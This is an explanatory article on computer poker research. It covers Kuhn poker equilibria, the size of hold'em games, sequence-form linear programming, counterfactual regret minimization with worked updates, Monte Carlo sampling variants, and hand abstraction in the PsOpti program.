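# Computer poker strength, from limit hold'em solvers to Libratus and Pluribus

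## Poker as a game of hidden information

Computer poker is the branch of AI research that builds programs to play poker and measures how well they play. Most of this research is on Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game. In 2003 researchers at the University of Alberta built the first competitive poker program, but no program had yet won a meaningful match against professionals. By 2019 programs had beaten professionals at two-player tables, first with fixed bet sizes and then with sizes the players chose, and also at a table of six. Researchers tracked this progress through matches between programs, calculations of how much a program could lose to a perfect opponent, and matches against professionals. Progress looks smoother by some of these measures than by others.

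In chess, checkers and backgammon, both players see everything that has happened, so game theorists call these games of perfect information. Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, found this kind of game more interesting. "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception," he said in a conversation recounted in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017).

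### A hand of heads-up Texas hold'em

Heads-up poker has two players. A match consists of many separately dealt hands, each called a game in the research literature. Before any cards are dealt, both players make a forced bet called a blind. The dealer posts the small blind, and the opponent posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards.

Four rounds of betting follow, called the pre-flop, flop, turn and river. Three public cards go face up on the table at the start of the flop, a fourth at the turn and a fifth at the river. On their turn, players can fold (give up the hand and the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise (match it and add more). When there is no bet to match, a call is known as a check and a raise as a bet. A call normally ends the round, and so do two checks. The dealer acts first before the flop and second in every later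 round. If nobody has folded by the end of the river, both players reveal their private cards in a showdown, and whoever can make the stronger five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. The players swap the role of dealer after each hand.

Suppose the blinds are 50 and 100 chips. The dealer raises to 300 and the opponent calls, so the pot holds 600 when the flop comes. The opponent checks and the dealer bets 400. The opponent must decide whether to pay 400 for a chance at a pot of 1,000, without knowing whether the dealer has a pair of aces or nothing.

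In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet and allow at most four bets per round, with the big blind counting as the first bet of the pre-flop round. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips, from a minimum (the big blind, or the last bet or raise of the round if that was larger) up to everything they have left (all-in). Most of the research uses the format of the Annual Computer Poker Competition (ACPC). Its no-limit game has had blinds of 50 and 100 since 2010 and gives each player 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Both players return to that amount after every hand, so each hand is an independent sample of the same game, as Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepStack*, their paper on the no-limit program of that name.

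Stakes vary from match to match, so researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). Poker players usually use big blinds per 100 hands; one big blind per 100 hands equals 10 mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 thousandths when posting the big blind and 500 when posting the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/g. Moravčík and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g, which is five chips a hand when the big blind is 100 chips. Bowling and colleagues cite the same number as what a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

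### Kuhn poker and its solution

Full hold'em is too large to work through on paper. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn reduced poker to three cards, which later writers usually label jack, queen and king. Each player antes one chip and draws one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 either passes or bets one chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds. If player 1 passes, player 2 can also pass, which leads to a showdown, or bet, and then player 1 must call or fold. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so a hand can play out in thirty ways.

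In Kuhn poker, a player holding the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. These are different states of the game, but the player has to act the same way in both. Game theorists call such a group of indistinguishable states an information set. Kuhn poker has 12 of them. Player 1 can hold any of three cards and may have to decide at two points, at the start and after passing and facing a bet, which makes six. Player 2 can also hold any of three cards and decides after either a pass or a bet, which makes the other six.

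A strategy gives a probability for every action at every information set. Since each decision in Kuhn poker offers only two actions, six numbers fully describe a player's strategy. The game is also zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but each player's average result is the same in all of them. This result is called the value of the game.

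Kuhn found every equilibrium of his game. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. Player 1 has a whole family, which depends on a number α that player 1 can set anywhere from 0 to 1/3:

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bets at the start | α | 0 | 3α |
| Player 1 calls after passing and facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Player 2 bets after a pass | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
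| Player 2 calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Betting the jack is a pure bluff, since the jack can never win a showdown. Passing with the king is the opposite deception, a trap that invites the opponent to bet. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) notes that both are part of equilibrium play, and that there is no equilibrium in which the players always act the same way with the same card.

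If player 2 never bets the jack after a pass, a bet always means the king, so player 1 should fold every queen. But then player 2 gains by betting every jack, because the bluff wins one chip instead of losing one when player 1 has the queen, and loses only one extra chip when player 1 has the king. Once player 2 bluffs with every jack, player 1 does better to call with every queen. The bluffs then lose money and player 2 should stop, which starts the cycle again, so no fixed rule is stable.

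If player 2 bluffs with one jack in three, player 1 has nothing to gain by calling more or less often with the queen. Player 2 also bets with every king, so a player 1 who holds the queen and faces a bet is up against the king three times out of four. Calling wins two chips once in four and loses two chips three times in four, for an average loss of one chip, the same as folding. Similar reasoning sets the rate at which player 2 calls with the queen at one in three. Player 1 always loses the one-chip ante by passing with the jack. If player 1 bluffs instead, the opponent has the king half the time and the bluff loses two chips. The other half of the time the opponent has the queen and calls once in three, so the bluff breaks even on average. Overall, bluffing also loses an average of one chip. Randomizing at these rates keeps the opponent from profiting by any adjustment, and the right rates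 depend on the size of the bet relative to the ante. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes and found that when the bet is twice the ante, player 1 never bluffs and player 2 bets only with the king.

The value of the original game is player 1's average result over the six deals. With α set to 0, player 1 loses one chip on average with the jack against either card. With the queen, player 1 wins 2/3 of a chip against the jack and loses 4/3 against the king. With the king, player 1 wins 4/3 against the jack and 1 against the queen. The six results add up to −1/3, so the value is −1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thought it plausible that player 1's disadvantage comes from having to act first.

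The two seats are unequal, so a fair comparison has each player sit in both. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on poker programs that learn to exploit weak play, averages its Kuhn poker results over the seats so that equal play scores zero rather than −1/18. In a two-player zero-sum game with alternating seats, an equilibrium strategy at least ties on average against any opponent, even one who knows the full strategy. Johanson's thesis on computer poker, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016), gives this guarantee as the reason equilibrium makes a good foundation for a program. The guarantee covers only the average, so a player can still lose any number of individual hands. Equilibrium play also does not target an opponent's mistakes, so it may win less from a weak player than a strategy designed for that player would.

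A best response is the strategy that wins the most against a fully known strategy. Exploitability is how much a strategy loses to its best response, compared with equilibrium play and averaged over both seats.

### Why chess-style search does not carry over

A chess program searches several moves ahead, scores each position it reaches at that depth, and works backwards to choose a move. This relies on each position having a value that doesn't depend on the moves that led to it, which positions in poker don't have.

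In Kuhn poker, player 1 may hold the queen, pass, and then face a bet from player 2. Calling loses two chips if player 2 never bluffs, loses one chip on average if player 2 bluffs with one jack in three, and breaks even if player 2 bluffs with every jack. Player 1 has the same card and has seen the same bets in all three cases, so the value of calling depends on how player 2 would have acted with a jack, which player 2 may not hold.

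Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser gives the winner two points instead of one whenever either player chooses scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every choice has an average result of zero. If player 1 uses those equilibrium values to search one move ahead, as a chess program would, all three moves score zero, and the scores give no reason to prefer the 40-40-20 mix. Always playing rock looks just as good, although an opponent who noticed would play paper. The search fails because it scores each action separately, while an action's value in this game depends on how often the player chooses it.

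A poker position can have a well-defined value, but only if it includes the probability that each player holds each possible card. Brown and colleagues imagine a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action at random using the probabilities for the card the player actually has. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card. The modified game is strategically the same as the original but has no private information. However, positions and moves are larger: a position now includes 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and a move consists of 156 numbers. Real opponents also don't announce their strategies, so a program playing against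 them can't know those probabilities for certain.

Moravčík and colleagues describe how hidden cards make reasoning about poker circular. What a player can infer from an opponent's bets depends on what the opponent believes about the player's cards, which depends on how the player has been betting. For years, competitive programs dealt with this by reasoning about the whole game at once and computing a complete strategy before the match, which made the size of the game the main practical obstacle.

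### The size of the games

The number of information sets matters more to a poker program than the number of game states, because its strategy needs an entry for each information set. In limit hold'em, the information sets in each round can be counted by multiplying the number of card combinations a player can see by the number of betting sequences that lead to a decision. This works because the cards do not affect which bets are legal, and betting in earlier rounds does not affect which bets are allowed later. At the river, a player can see about 56 billion combinations of private and public cards, and 5,670 betting sequences lead to a decision. Multiplying these gives about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, nearly all of those in the game.

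No-limit is harder to count, since every bet changes how many chips remain for later ones. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, avoided listing the sequences one by one. He counted how many of them lead to each combination of chips remaining and bet to be matched, and carried those counts forward from round to round. His figures for three heads-up games in the competition are:

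| Game | Game states | Information sets | Information sets without suit symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3.16 × 10^17 | 3.19 × 10^14 | 1.38 × 10^13 |
| No-limit, 2009 (blinds 1 and 2, stacks of 400) | 1.38 × 10^51 | 1.39 × 10^48 | 6.00 × 10^46 |
| No-limit, from 2010 (blinds 50 and 100, stacks of 20,000) | 6.31 × 10^164 | 6.38 × 10^161 | 2.76 × 10^160 |

In the last column, hands count as identical if swapping suits turns one into the other. This loses nothing of strategic importance, and before the flop, for example, it reduces the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards to 169.

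The figure usually quoted for no-limit is roughly 10^160, but it depends heavily on chip size. Stacks were 200 big blinds deep in both 2009 and 2010, yet the 2010 game is more than 10^113 times larger because the competitors chose to divide the same stakes into smaller chips, which multiplied the legal bet sizes. Johanson himself doubted that a program gains much by distinguishing a bet of 101 chips from one of 99 when the stack is 20,000. The count is a better guide to the space needed to write out a strategy for every situation than to how much strategy there is to learn.

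Bowling and colleagues point out that heads-up limit hold'em has fewer game states than checkers, yet a program beat the checkers world champion in a game 17 years before one won a meaningful poker match against professionals. Poker took longer partly because hidden information ruled out the search methods that had worked in checkers. The game also had too many information sets for the computers of the time to compute a complete strategy. Programs for both forms of hold'em therefore began with abstraction, solving a smaller game that groups similar hands or allows only some bet sizes.

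The main dates in the record are these:

- 2003: University of Alberta researchers publish PsOpti, a game-theoretic program for heads-up limit hold'em.
- 2006: The Annual Computer Poker Competition takes place for the first time.
- 2007: Counterfactual regret minimization, a method of computing equilibria through self-play, appears.
- 2007: Alberta's program Polaris plays professionals at heads-up limit.
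- 2008: Polaris plays a second match against professionals.
- 2011: Johanson and colleagues publish a practical way to compute exact exploitability in heads-up limit.
- January 2015: *Science* publishes the work behind Cepheus, another Alberta program for heads-up limit.
- 2015: The program Claudico plays a team of professionals at heads-up no-limit.
- November and December 2016: DeepStack plays 33 professionals at heads-up no-limit.
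- January 2017: Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, plays four heads-up no-limit specialists.
- July 2019: *Science* publishes the work on Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit.

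## Counterfactual regret minimization, step by step

Even a simplified version of hold'em is a very large game, and solving it requires an algorithm that can find an equilibrium at that size. An algorithm that can handle larger games lets a team simplify less, which tends to make the program stronger. Early teams used linear programming, which finds exact equilibria but runs out of memory on large games. In 2007 a group at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which improves a strategy by playing it against itself many times. CFR became the most widely used method in the annual competition.

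### Linear programming and the sequence form

A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. Any two-player zero-sum game can be written in this form. The oldest approach lists every deterministic strategy for each player, where a strategy fixes one action for every information set, and computes the average result for every pair. The program then finds the probabilities over player 1's strategies that give the best result against player 2's best reply. According to von Stengel's *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (1999), John von Neumann and George Dantzig noted this connection between games and linear programming in the late 1940s.

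This approach is impractical for all but the smallest games because there are too many deterministic strategies. In Kuhn poker, each player has six two-way decisions and therefore 2^6 = 64 deterministic strategies, so the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 results. Each additional two-way decision doubles a player's number of strategies. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 deterministic strategies. Bowling and colleagues write that even a few dozen decision points make the method impractical.

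The sequence form avoids this growth by describing a strategy through sequences of a player's own actions. When player 1 holds the queen in Kuhn poker, the possible sequences are bet, pass, pass then call, and pass then fold. Each sequence gets a number x, the probability that player 1 makes all the choices in it when the opponent's actions allow. The numbers must satisfy two constraints:

x(bet) + x(pass) = 1

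x(pass, call) + x(pass, fold) = x(pass)

Dividing x(pass, call) by x(pass) gives the probability of calling after a pass. Each player has 13 sequences over the three cards, including the empty sequence. The average result of the game is a sum over the 30 ways a hand can play out, so the table of results needs only 30 entries instead of 4,096. In general, the linear program grows in proportion to the game tree, whereas the older version grew exponentially.

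Romanovsky (1962) published this result in a three-page Russian paper, *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*. English-speaking researchers long overlooked it. In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo found a related algorithm that used sequences for one player and deterministic strategies for the other. Later in the decade, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel used sequences for both players.

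The Alberta group built its 2003 program, PsOpti, by applying the sequence form to simplified versions of limit hold'em. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used the sequence form to solve Rhode Island hold'em, an invented poker game with 3.94 million information sets after they removed symmetries.

Memory then became the obstacle, because a standard solver stores a payoff for every way the game can end. Once five public cards are on the table, a player may hold any of 1,081 pairs of private cards, so each betting sequence has 1,081 information sets. The two players' hands can be combined in about 1.07 million ways, each with its own payoff. Memory use therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of information sets.

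*Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) showed that this limit came from how solvers stored the payoffs. The stronger hand wins a showdown, so a payoff table sorted by hand strength has a regular triangular pattern. Zhang and Sandholm split such tables into products of matrices with far fewer entries. Linear programming then competed with even poker-specific versions of CFR on the final stages of poker hands, and it could also find exact solutions. This work came too late to affect the matches of 2007 to 2019. In 2021, *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* still described most off-the-shelf linear programming algorithms as unviable for large games.

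### Regret matching

CFR builds on regret matching, a rule for making the same decision many times that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have won by always choosing that action instead of what was played. The player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret. If three actions have total regrets of +6, +2 and −5, the player next chooses them with probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each with equal probability.

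Under this rule, average regret per round falls toward zero (or below it) whatever the opponent does. A player could apply the rule to poker by treating each deterministic strategy as one action, but would then need more than 10^86 regrets for Leduc hold'em. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed how to keep separate regrets at each information set instead, which is the central idea of CFR.

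### The steps of an iteration

CFR starts with a strategy for each player that gives every action equal probability. In each iteration, the algorithm goes through the game tree and calculates how each action compares with the current strategy. This takes the reach probability of each game state h, which is the product of the probabilities of all the deals and actions leading to it. For player i, this splits into two parts:

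π(h) = πᵢ(h) × π₋ᵢ(h)

The first part, πᵢ(h), comes from player i's own actions, and the second, π₋ᵢ(h), comes from the opponent's actions and the deal. The counterfactual value of action a at information set I uses only the second part:

v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × u(h, a), summed over every state h in I

Here u(h, a) is player i's average result from taking action a in state h if both players follow their current strategies afterwards. Leaving out πᵢ(h) amounts to assuming that player i did everything possible to reach I, which is why the value is called counterfactual. If the formula included player i's own probability, an information set that the current strategy avoids would have no weight, and CFR could never correct bad play there, even if good play would make the set worth reaching.

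The value of the information set under the current strategy σ is the average over its actions:

v(I) = Σ σ(I, a) × v(I, a), summed over every action a

The instantaneous regret of an action in iteration t is the difference between these values, and its cumulative regret after T iterations is the total so far:

rᵗ(I, a) = vᵗ(I, a) − vᵗ(I)

Rᵀ(I, a) = r¹(I, a) + r²(I, a) + … + rᵀ(I, a)

Regret matching then gives the strategy for the next iteration:

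σᵀ⁺¹(I, a) = max(0, Rᵀ(I, a)) / Σ max(0, Rᵀ(I, b)), summed over every action b

As before, if no action has positive regret, all of them get equal probability. When the run ends, CFR returns the average of the strategies from all the iterations, not the last one:

average strategy(I, a) = Σ πᵢᵗ(I) × σᵗ(I, a) / Σ πᵢᵗ(I), both summed over iterations 1 to T

The weight πᵢᵗ(I) is player i's own probability of playing to reach I in iteration t. If player 1 bets with every card in some iteration, that iteration's plan for play after a pass has no effect on the game and gets no weight in the average.

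These formulas follow the modern notation in Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. The original paper divides regrets by the number of iterations, which does not change the resulting strategies.

CFR stores two running totals for every action at every information set, one for regret and one for the average strategy. For Kuhn poker, that makes 48 numbers. The algorithm can compute payoffs from the rules as needed, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of information sets. Bowling and colleagues report that by 2012 researchers had used CFR to solve simplified hold'em games with as many as 38 billion information sets.

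### A worked update in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough that a reader can work through CFR by hand, and the tutorial *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* also uses it as an example. Suppose player 1 has bet and player 2 holds the queen. In the first iteration, both players choose each action with probability 1/2.

Player 1 holds either the jack or the king. Each of these deals has probability 1/6, and player 1 bets half the time with either card, so π₋ᵢ(h) is 1/12 for both states. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king. Folding loses the one-chip ante in both cases. The counterfactual values are therefore:

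v(call) = 1/12 × 2 + 1/12 × (−2) = 0

v(fold) = 1/12 × (−1) + 1/12 × (−1) = −1/6

The current strategy calls half the time, so its value is −1/12. The regret for calling is 0 − (−1/12) = +1/12, and the regret for folding is −1/6 − (−1/12) = −1/12. Only calling has positive regret, so in the second iteration player 2 always calls with the queen.

CFR updates the other eleven information sets in the same way. The next table shows three of the betting rates over four iterations. The last column gives the counterfactual value of calling with the queen minus that of folding. This difference equals (3j − k)/6 when player 1 bets the jack with probability j and the king with probability k.

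| Iteration | Player 1 bets the jack | Player 1 bets the king | Player 2 calls with the queen | Calling minus folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | +1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/3 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1 | +1/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −1/18 |

Bluffing with the jack does well in the first iteration because player 2 folds half the time, even with the king. In the second iteration, player 2 calls with every queen and king, so player 1 bluffs less often in the third iteration and stops in the fourth. Once player 1 stops bluffing, player 2 does better by folding the queen than by calling with it.

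Player 2 nevertheless keeps calling for at least three more iterations, because folding's cumulative regret is about −0.42 after the fourth iteration and can rise by at most 1/6 per iteration. CFR+, the later variant used to solve limit hold'em, avoids this delay by resetting negative totals to zero.

### Why the average strategy approaches an equilibrium

The strategies in individual iterations can keep swinging between extremes. The guarantee for their average starts with a theorem by Zinkevich and colleagues about a player's overall regret, which is how much more the player would have won over all the iterations with the single best fixed strategy:

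overall regret ≤ Σ max(0, largest Rᵀ(I, a) at I), summed over the player's information sets I

Roughly, a player can switch to the best fixed strategy by changing one information set at a time, starting with the last decisions and working back. Each change raises the player's payoff by at most the positive regret at that information set. So if regret is low at every information set, overall regret is low too.

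Regret matching keeps each of those terms small. Zinkevich and colleagues combined the two results into a bound on average overall regret after T iterations:

average overall regret ≤ Δ × N × √A / √T

Here Δ is the difference between the player's best and worst possible results, N is the number of the player's information sets, and A is the largest number of actions available at any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

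In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, N is 6 and A is 2, so the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 chips per hand after about 11.5 million iterations. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) proved a tighter bound that reduces this to about 3.8 million iterations for player 1. CFR usually converges much faster than either bound guarantees.

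If both players have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε, and player 1's average result is w. The game is zero-sum, so player 2's average result is −w. No fixed strategy for player 1 would have won more than w + ε on average against the strategies player 2 used. A fixed strategy has the same average result against those strategies in turn as it has against their average, so player 1's best response to player 2's average strategy wins at most w + ε. By the same argument, player 2's best response to player 1's average strategy wins at most −w + ε.

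The two add up to 2ε, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies. A program that plays these strategies in alternating seats has an exploitability of half that sum, or at most ε.

This argument also explains why player 2's calling rate with the queen approaches one in three. If player 2 calls with probability c and always calls with the king, the counterfactual value of bluffing with the jack minus that of passing is (1 − 3c)/6. Over many iterations, the total difference depends only on the average of c. If that average stayed below 1/3, regret for not bluffing would grow in proportion to the number of iterations, but by the theorem it can grow no faster than the square root of that number.

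If player 2's average rate of calling with the queen stayed above 1/3, player 1 would do better to stop bluffing with the jack. Player 1 would also do better to keep betting the king, provided player 2 bluffs at its equilibrium rate. Nearly every bet would then be made with a king, and player 2's regret for not folding the queen would grow too fast. The average can therefore settle only at 1/3, although player 2 may always call in one iteration and always fold in another.

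### Monte Carlo CFR

Basic CFR goes through the entire game tree in every iteration, which takes too long in large games. For their poker experiments, Zinkevich and colleagues sampled one deal per iteration and updated only the information sets that the deal could reach. Their largest simplified version of limit hold'em had 1.65 × 10^12 states and 57 million information sets, but a single deal reached only 18,496 states and 6,378 information sets. One processor core could run about 750 iterations per second.

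After 200 million iterations, or less than two days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability within the simplified game was below 13 mbb/g. By then the algorithm had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days, exploitability was 2.2 mbb/g. The strategy could still lose much more in real hold'em, where an opponent can exploit distinctions that the simplified game leaves out.

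Zinkevich and colleagues also solved three smaller versions and found that the number of iterations needed grew in proportion to the number of information sets. The largest game in these experiments had about 10^12 states, roughly a hundred times more than earlier methods had handled.

Lanctot and colleagues generalized this shortcut into a family of algorithms called Monte Carlo CFR. In each iteration, the algorithm samples some of the ways the game can end, calculates regrets from those alone, and divides each ending's contribution by the probability of sampling it. Endings that are rarely sampled therefore count for more when they are, so the average update is the same as in full CFR.

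External sampling picks the cards and the opponent's actions at random but tries every action of the player whose strategy it is updating. The earlier example was the first Kuhn poker update for player 2 with the queen. There is a 1/12 chance of sampling a hand where player 1 bets with the jack against this queen. Calling then wins two chips and folding loses one, so the regret for calling is +1.5. There is also a 1/12 chance that player 1 bets with the king against it, which makes the regret −0.5. The other 10/12 of the time, this information set gets no update. No single sample matches the full calculation, but the average does, at 1.5/12 − 0.5/12 = +1/12.

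Because of this noise, the algorithm needs more iterations. The regret bound that holds with 95% probability for external sampling is about 7.3 times as large as the bound for full CFR, so reaching the same guarantee can take about 54 times as many iterations. This factor stays the same as the game gets larger, while the reduction in computation per iteration grows. If both players make about the same number of decisions, the computation per iteration grows only with the square root of the number of game states.

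Outcome sampling goes further and samples a single play of the game per iteration, updating only the information sets reached in that play. Each iteration takes even less computation, but dividing by the small probability of one complete sequence of events can produce very large updates, and the regret bound grows accordingly. The method can run on samples of the opponent's play without knowing the opponent's strategy.

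Lanctot and colleagues timed the three methods on games with tens of millions of states:

| Game | Full CFR, per iteration | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker with a 500-card deck | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel, a bidding card game | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent tic-tac-toe, with delayed disclosure of moves | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and Monster, a pursuit game | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

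Sampling helps only if the computation it saves per iteration outweighs the noise it adds, so the researchers also compared accuracy after the same amount of work. External sampling outperformed full CFR in all four games, though only slightly in latent tic-tac-toe. In Goofspiel, both sampling methods needed a few million visits to game states to reach the accuracy that full CFR reached after 2.5 billion. Outcome sampling was the best method in Goofspiel but did worse than full CFR in latent tic-tac-toe.

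Sampling became even more important in no-limit hold'em. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* notes that the game tree is too large for even a moderate number of complete passes, so the developers of Libratus and Pluribus had to compute their initial strategies without them. They used Monte Carlo CFR for Libratus.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium requires a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, meaning that the players never forget what they have seen or done.

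The bound on a player's own regret does not depend on the number of opponents or their payoffs. The proof requires a two-player, zero-sum game only when it combines the players' results, so that one player's w cancels the other's −w. This cancellation fails in games where both players can gain, or with three or more players. In those games, every player can have low regret and still be able to gain by abandoning the average strategy. CFR can still run on them, as it later did for six-player poker, but this proof does not apply.

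Perfect recall matters because CFR handles each information set separately. If players forget their own earlier actions, one information set can contain states they reached by playing differently. The best action at that information set then depends on their choices elsewhere, and low regret at every information set no longer ensures low overall regret.

Competition entrants often deliberately gave up perfect recall, because a program that discards details of earlier rounds has more memory left for distinguishing between hands in the current one. Bowling and colleagues call such simplifications powerful but unsound.

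### The excessive gap technique

The main rival to CFR in the competition was the excessive gap technique, a general optimization method by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov that Gilpin, Sandholm and colleagues adapted to games in 2007. A player's best response can switch abruptly from one action to another after a tiny change in the opponent's strategy. The technique penalizes moving away from a mixed strategy, so that each player's response changes gradually. It then reduces the penalties step by step while maintaining a condition that limits how far the strategies can be from equilibrium, and this limit shrinks with the penalties.

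After T iterations, the guaranteed error of the excessive gap technique is proportional to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for CFR. Reducing it to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many iterations with the excessive gap technique and a hundred times as many with CFR. Lanctot and colleagues wrote that by 2009 both methods could solve games with up to 10^12 states, about 10,000 times more than sequence-form linear programming could.

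Few competition entrants used the technique despite its better guarantee. Bowling and colleagues explain that it was harder to combine with sampling and could not use simplified games with imperfect recall. *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2018) adds that methods of this type are complicated to implement, while researchers had spent more than a decade improving CFR.

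Kroer and colleagues tested both approaches on two final betting rounds from Libratus's play, with 54 million and 176 million possible endings. Their best version of the excessive gap technique and CFR+ both took about 400 iterations to reduce the players' combined regret to one thousandth of a big blind. But each iteration of the excessive gap technique required more work, so it had to evaluate strategies against the payoff table about 1,800 times, compared with about 800 for CFR+. CFR+ did far better than its theoretical guarantee in these tests, though it began to slow down at very high accuracy in the smaller game.

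## Abstraction: solving a smaller version of the game

The best algorithms of 2009 could solve games with up to about 10^12 states, but both forms of heads-up hold'em are far larger. Until about 2015, the developers of nearly every strong program got around this in three steps, which Johanson calls the abstraction-solving-translation procedure. They designed a smaller game, called an abstraction, that kept as much of the strategy of hold'em as possible while remaining small enough to solve. They computed an approximate equilibrium of that game with an algorithm such as CFR. During a match, the program then looked up the situation in the smaller game that best matched the real one and used the probabilities stored there.

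Limit programs mainly shrank the game by playing groups of similar hands the same way. No-limit programs also had to ignore most legal bet sizes.

### Grouping hands into buckets

Merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits loses nothing. It reduces the 22,100 possible flops to 1,755, and Johanson, Waugh and colleagues used this reduction to speed up their calculations in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. But there are only 24 ways to rearrange four suits, so merging hands this way can never make the game more than 24 times smaller. Any further reduction means grouping hands that a perfect player would sometimes play differently. Researchers call these groups buckets.

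The simplest buckets use hand strength, the chance of holding the better hand against an opponent with random cards. Rubin and Watson (2011), in *Computer poker*, give the formula:

hand strength = (wins + ties/2) / (wins + ties + losses)

Developers measure a hand's strength by counting how it fares against every pair of private cards the opponent could have. Before the river, new public cards can still change the result, so developers average the hand's strength over all the public cards that could come. They then rank hands by this expected hand strength and divide the ranking into, for example, ten equal buckets.

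Two hands can have the same expected strength but differ in important ways. Suppose one hand will have a strength of 0.5 whatever cards come, while another will end at 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. Both have an expected strength of 0.5, but the second is easier to profit from because its holder will know by the river whether to bet or give up. Averaging the squares of the strengths distinguishes the hands, giving 0.25 for the first and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 for the second. The Alberta group used this measure, expected hand strength squared, in many of its programs.

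Later abstractions compared hands by the whole distribution of strengths they could have by the end. The developers made a histogram of these strengths for each hand, then sorted the histograms with k-means clustering, which starts with k provisional centers, assigns each hand to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its hands, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Johanson and his co-authors measured the distance between histograms with the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one histogram into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. In the example above, all the probability must move 0.4, so the two hands are 0.4 apart despite having the same expected strength. No cards come after the river, so there they clustered hands by their strength against each of eight groups of opposing hands.

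### How PsOpti was built

Billings, Burch and colleagues introduced PsOpti, the first competitive program of this kind, in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003). They replaced a game they estimated at about 10^18 states with a set of models of about 10^7 states each. Solving the linear programs took less than a day and up to two gigabytes of memory.

That left room for only six or seven buckets per player in each round. All but one of these grouped hands by strength, and the top buckets held fewer hands so that the program could distinguish more finely between hands worth raising. The remaining bucket held weak hands with a good chance of improving, such as four cards to a flush. Billings and colleagues found that most of the bluffs in the solutions came from this bucket.

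The models used buckets instead of cards. With seven buckets for each player, the two players could be in any of 49 pairs of buckets, and the models represented a new public card as a move from one pair to another. The researchers estimated the probability of each move by enumerating or sampling real deals.

They also simplified the betting. Allowing three bets per round instead of four made little difference to the strategy, but allowing only two changed it radically. Even with three bets, a model could cover only three of the four rounds. One type of model ran from the pre-flop to the turn, after which there was no more betting and each player received the average result over the 44 possible river cards. Another type began at the flop.

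The researchers combined these pieces in different ways. PsOpti1 took its pre-flop play from Alex Selby's solution of a game with only pre-flop betting. It then switched to one of four flop-to-river models, depending on the size of the pot. These models assumed that each player was equally likely to hold any cards, regardless of the pre-flop betting. PsOpti2 used a pre-flop model to estimate which hands each player would still have after each betting sequence, and passed the estimates to seven later models. PsOpti2 lost to PsOpti1 by 90 mbb/g, although it should have been the better program. The researchers later found programming errors and suspected that PsOpti2's pre-flop buckets were poorly chosen.

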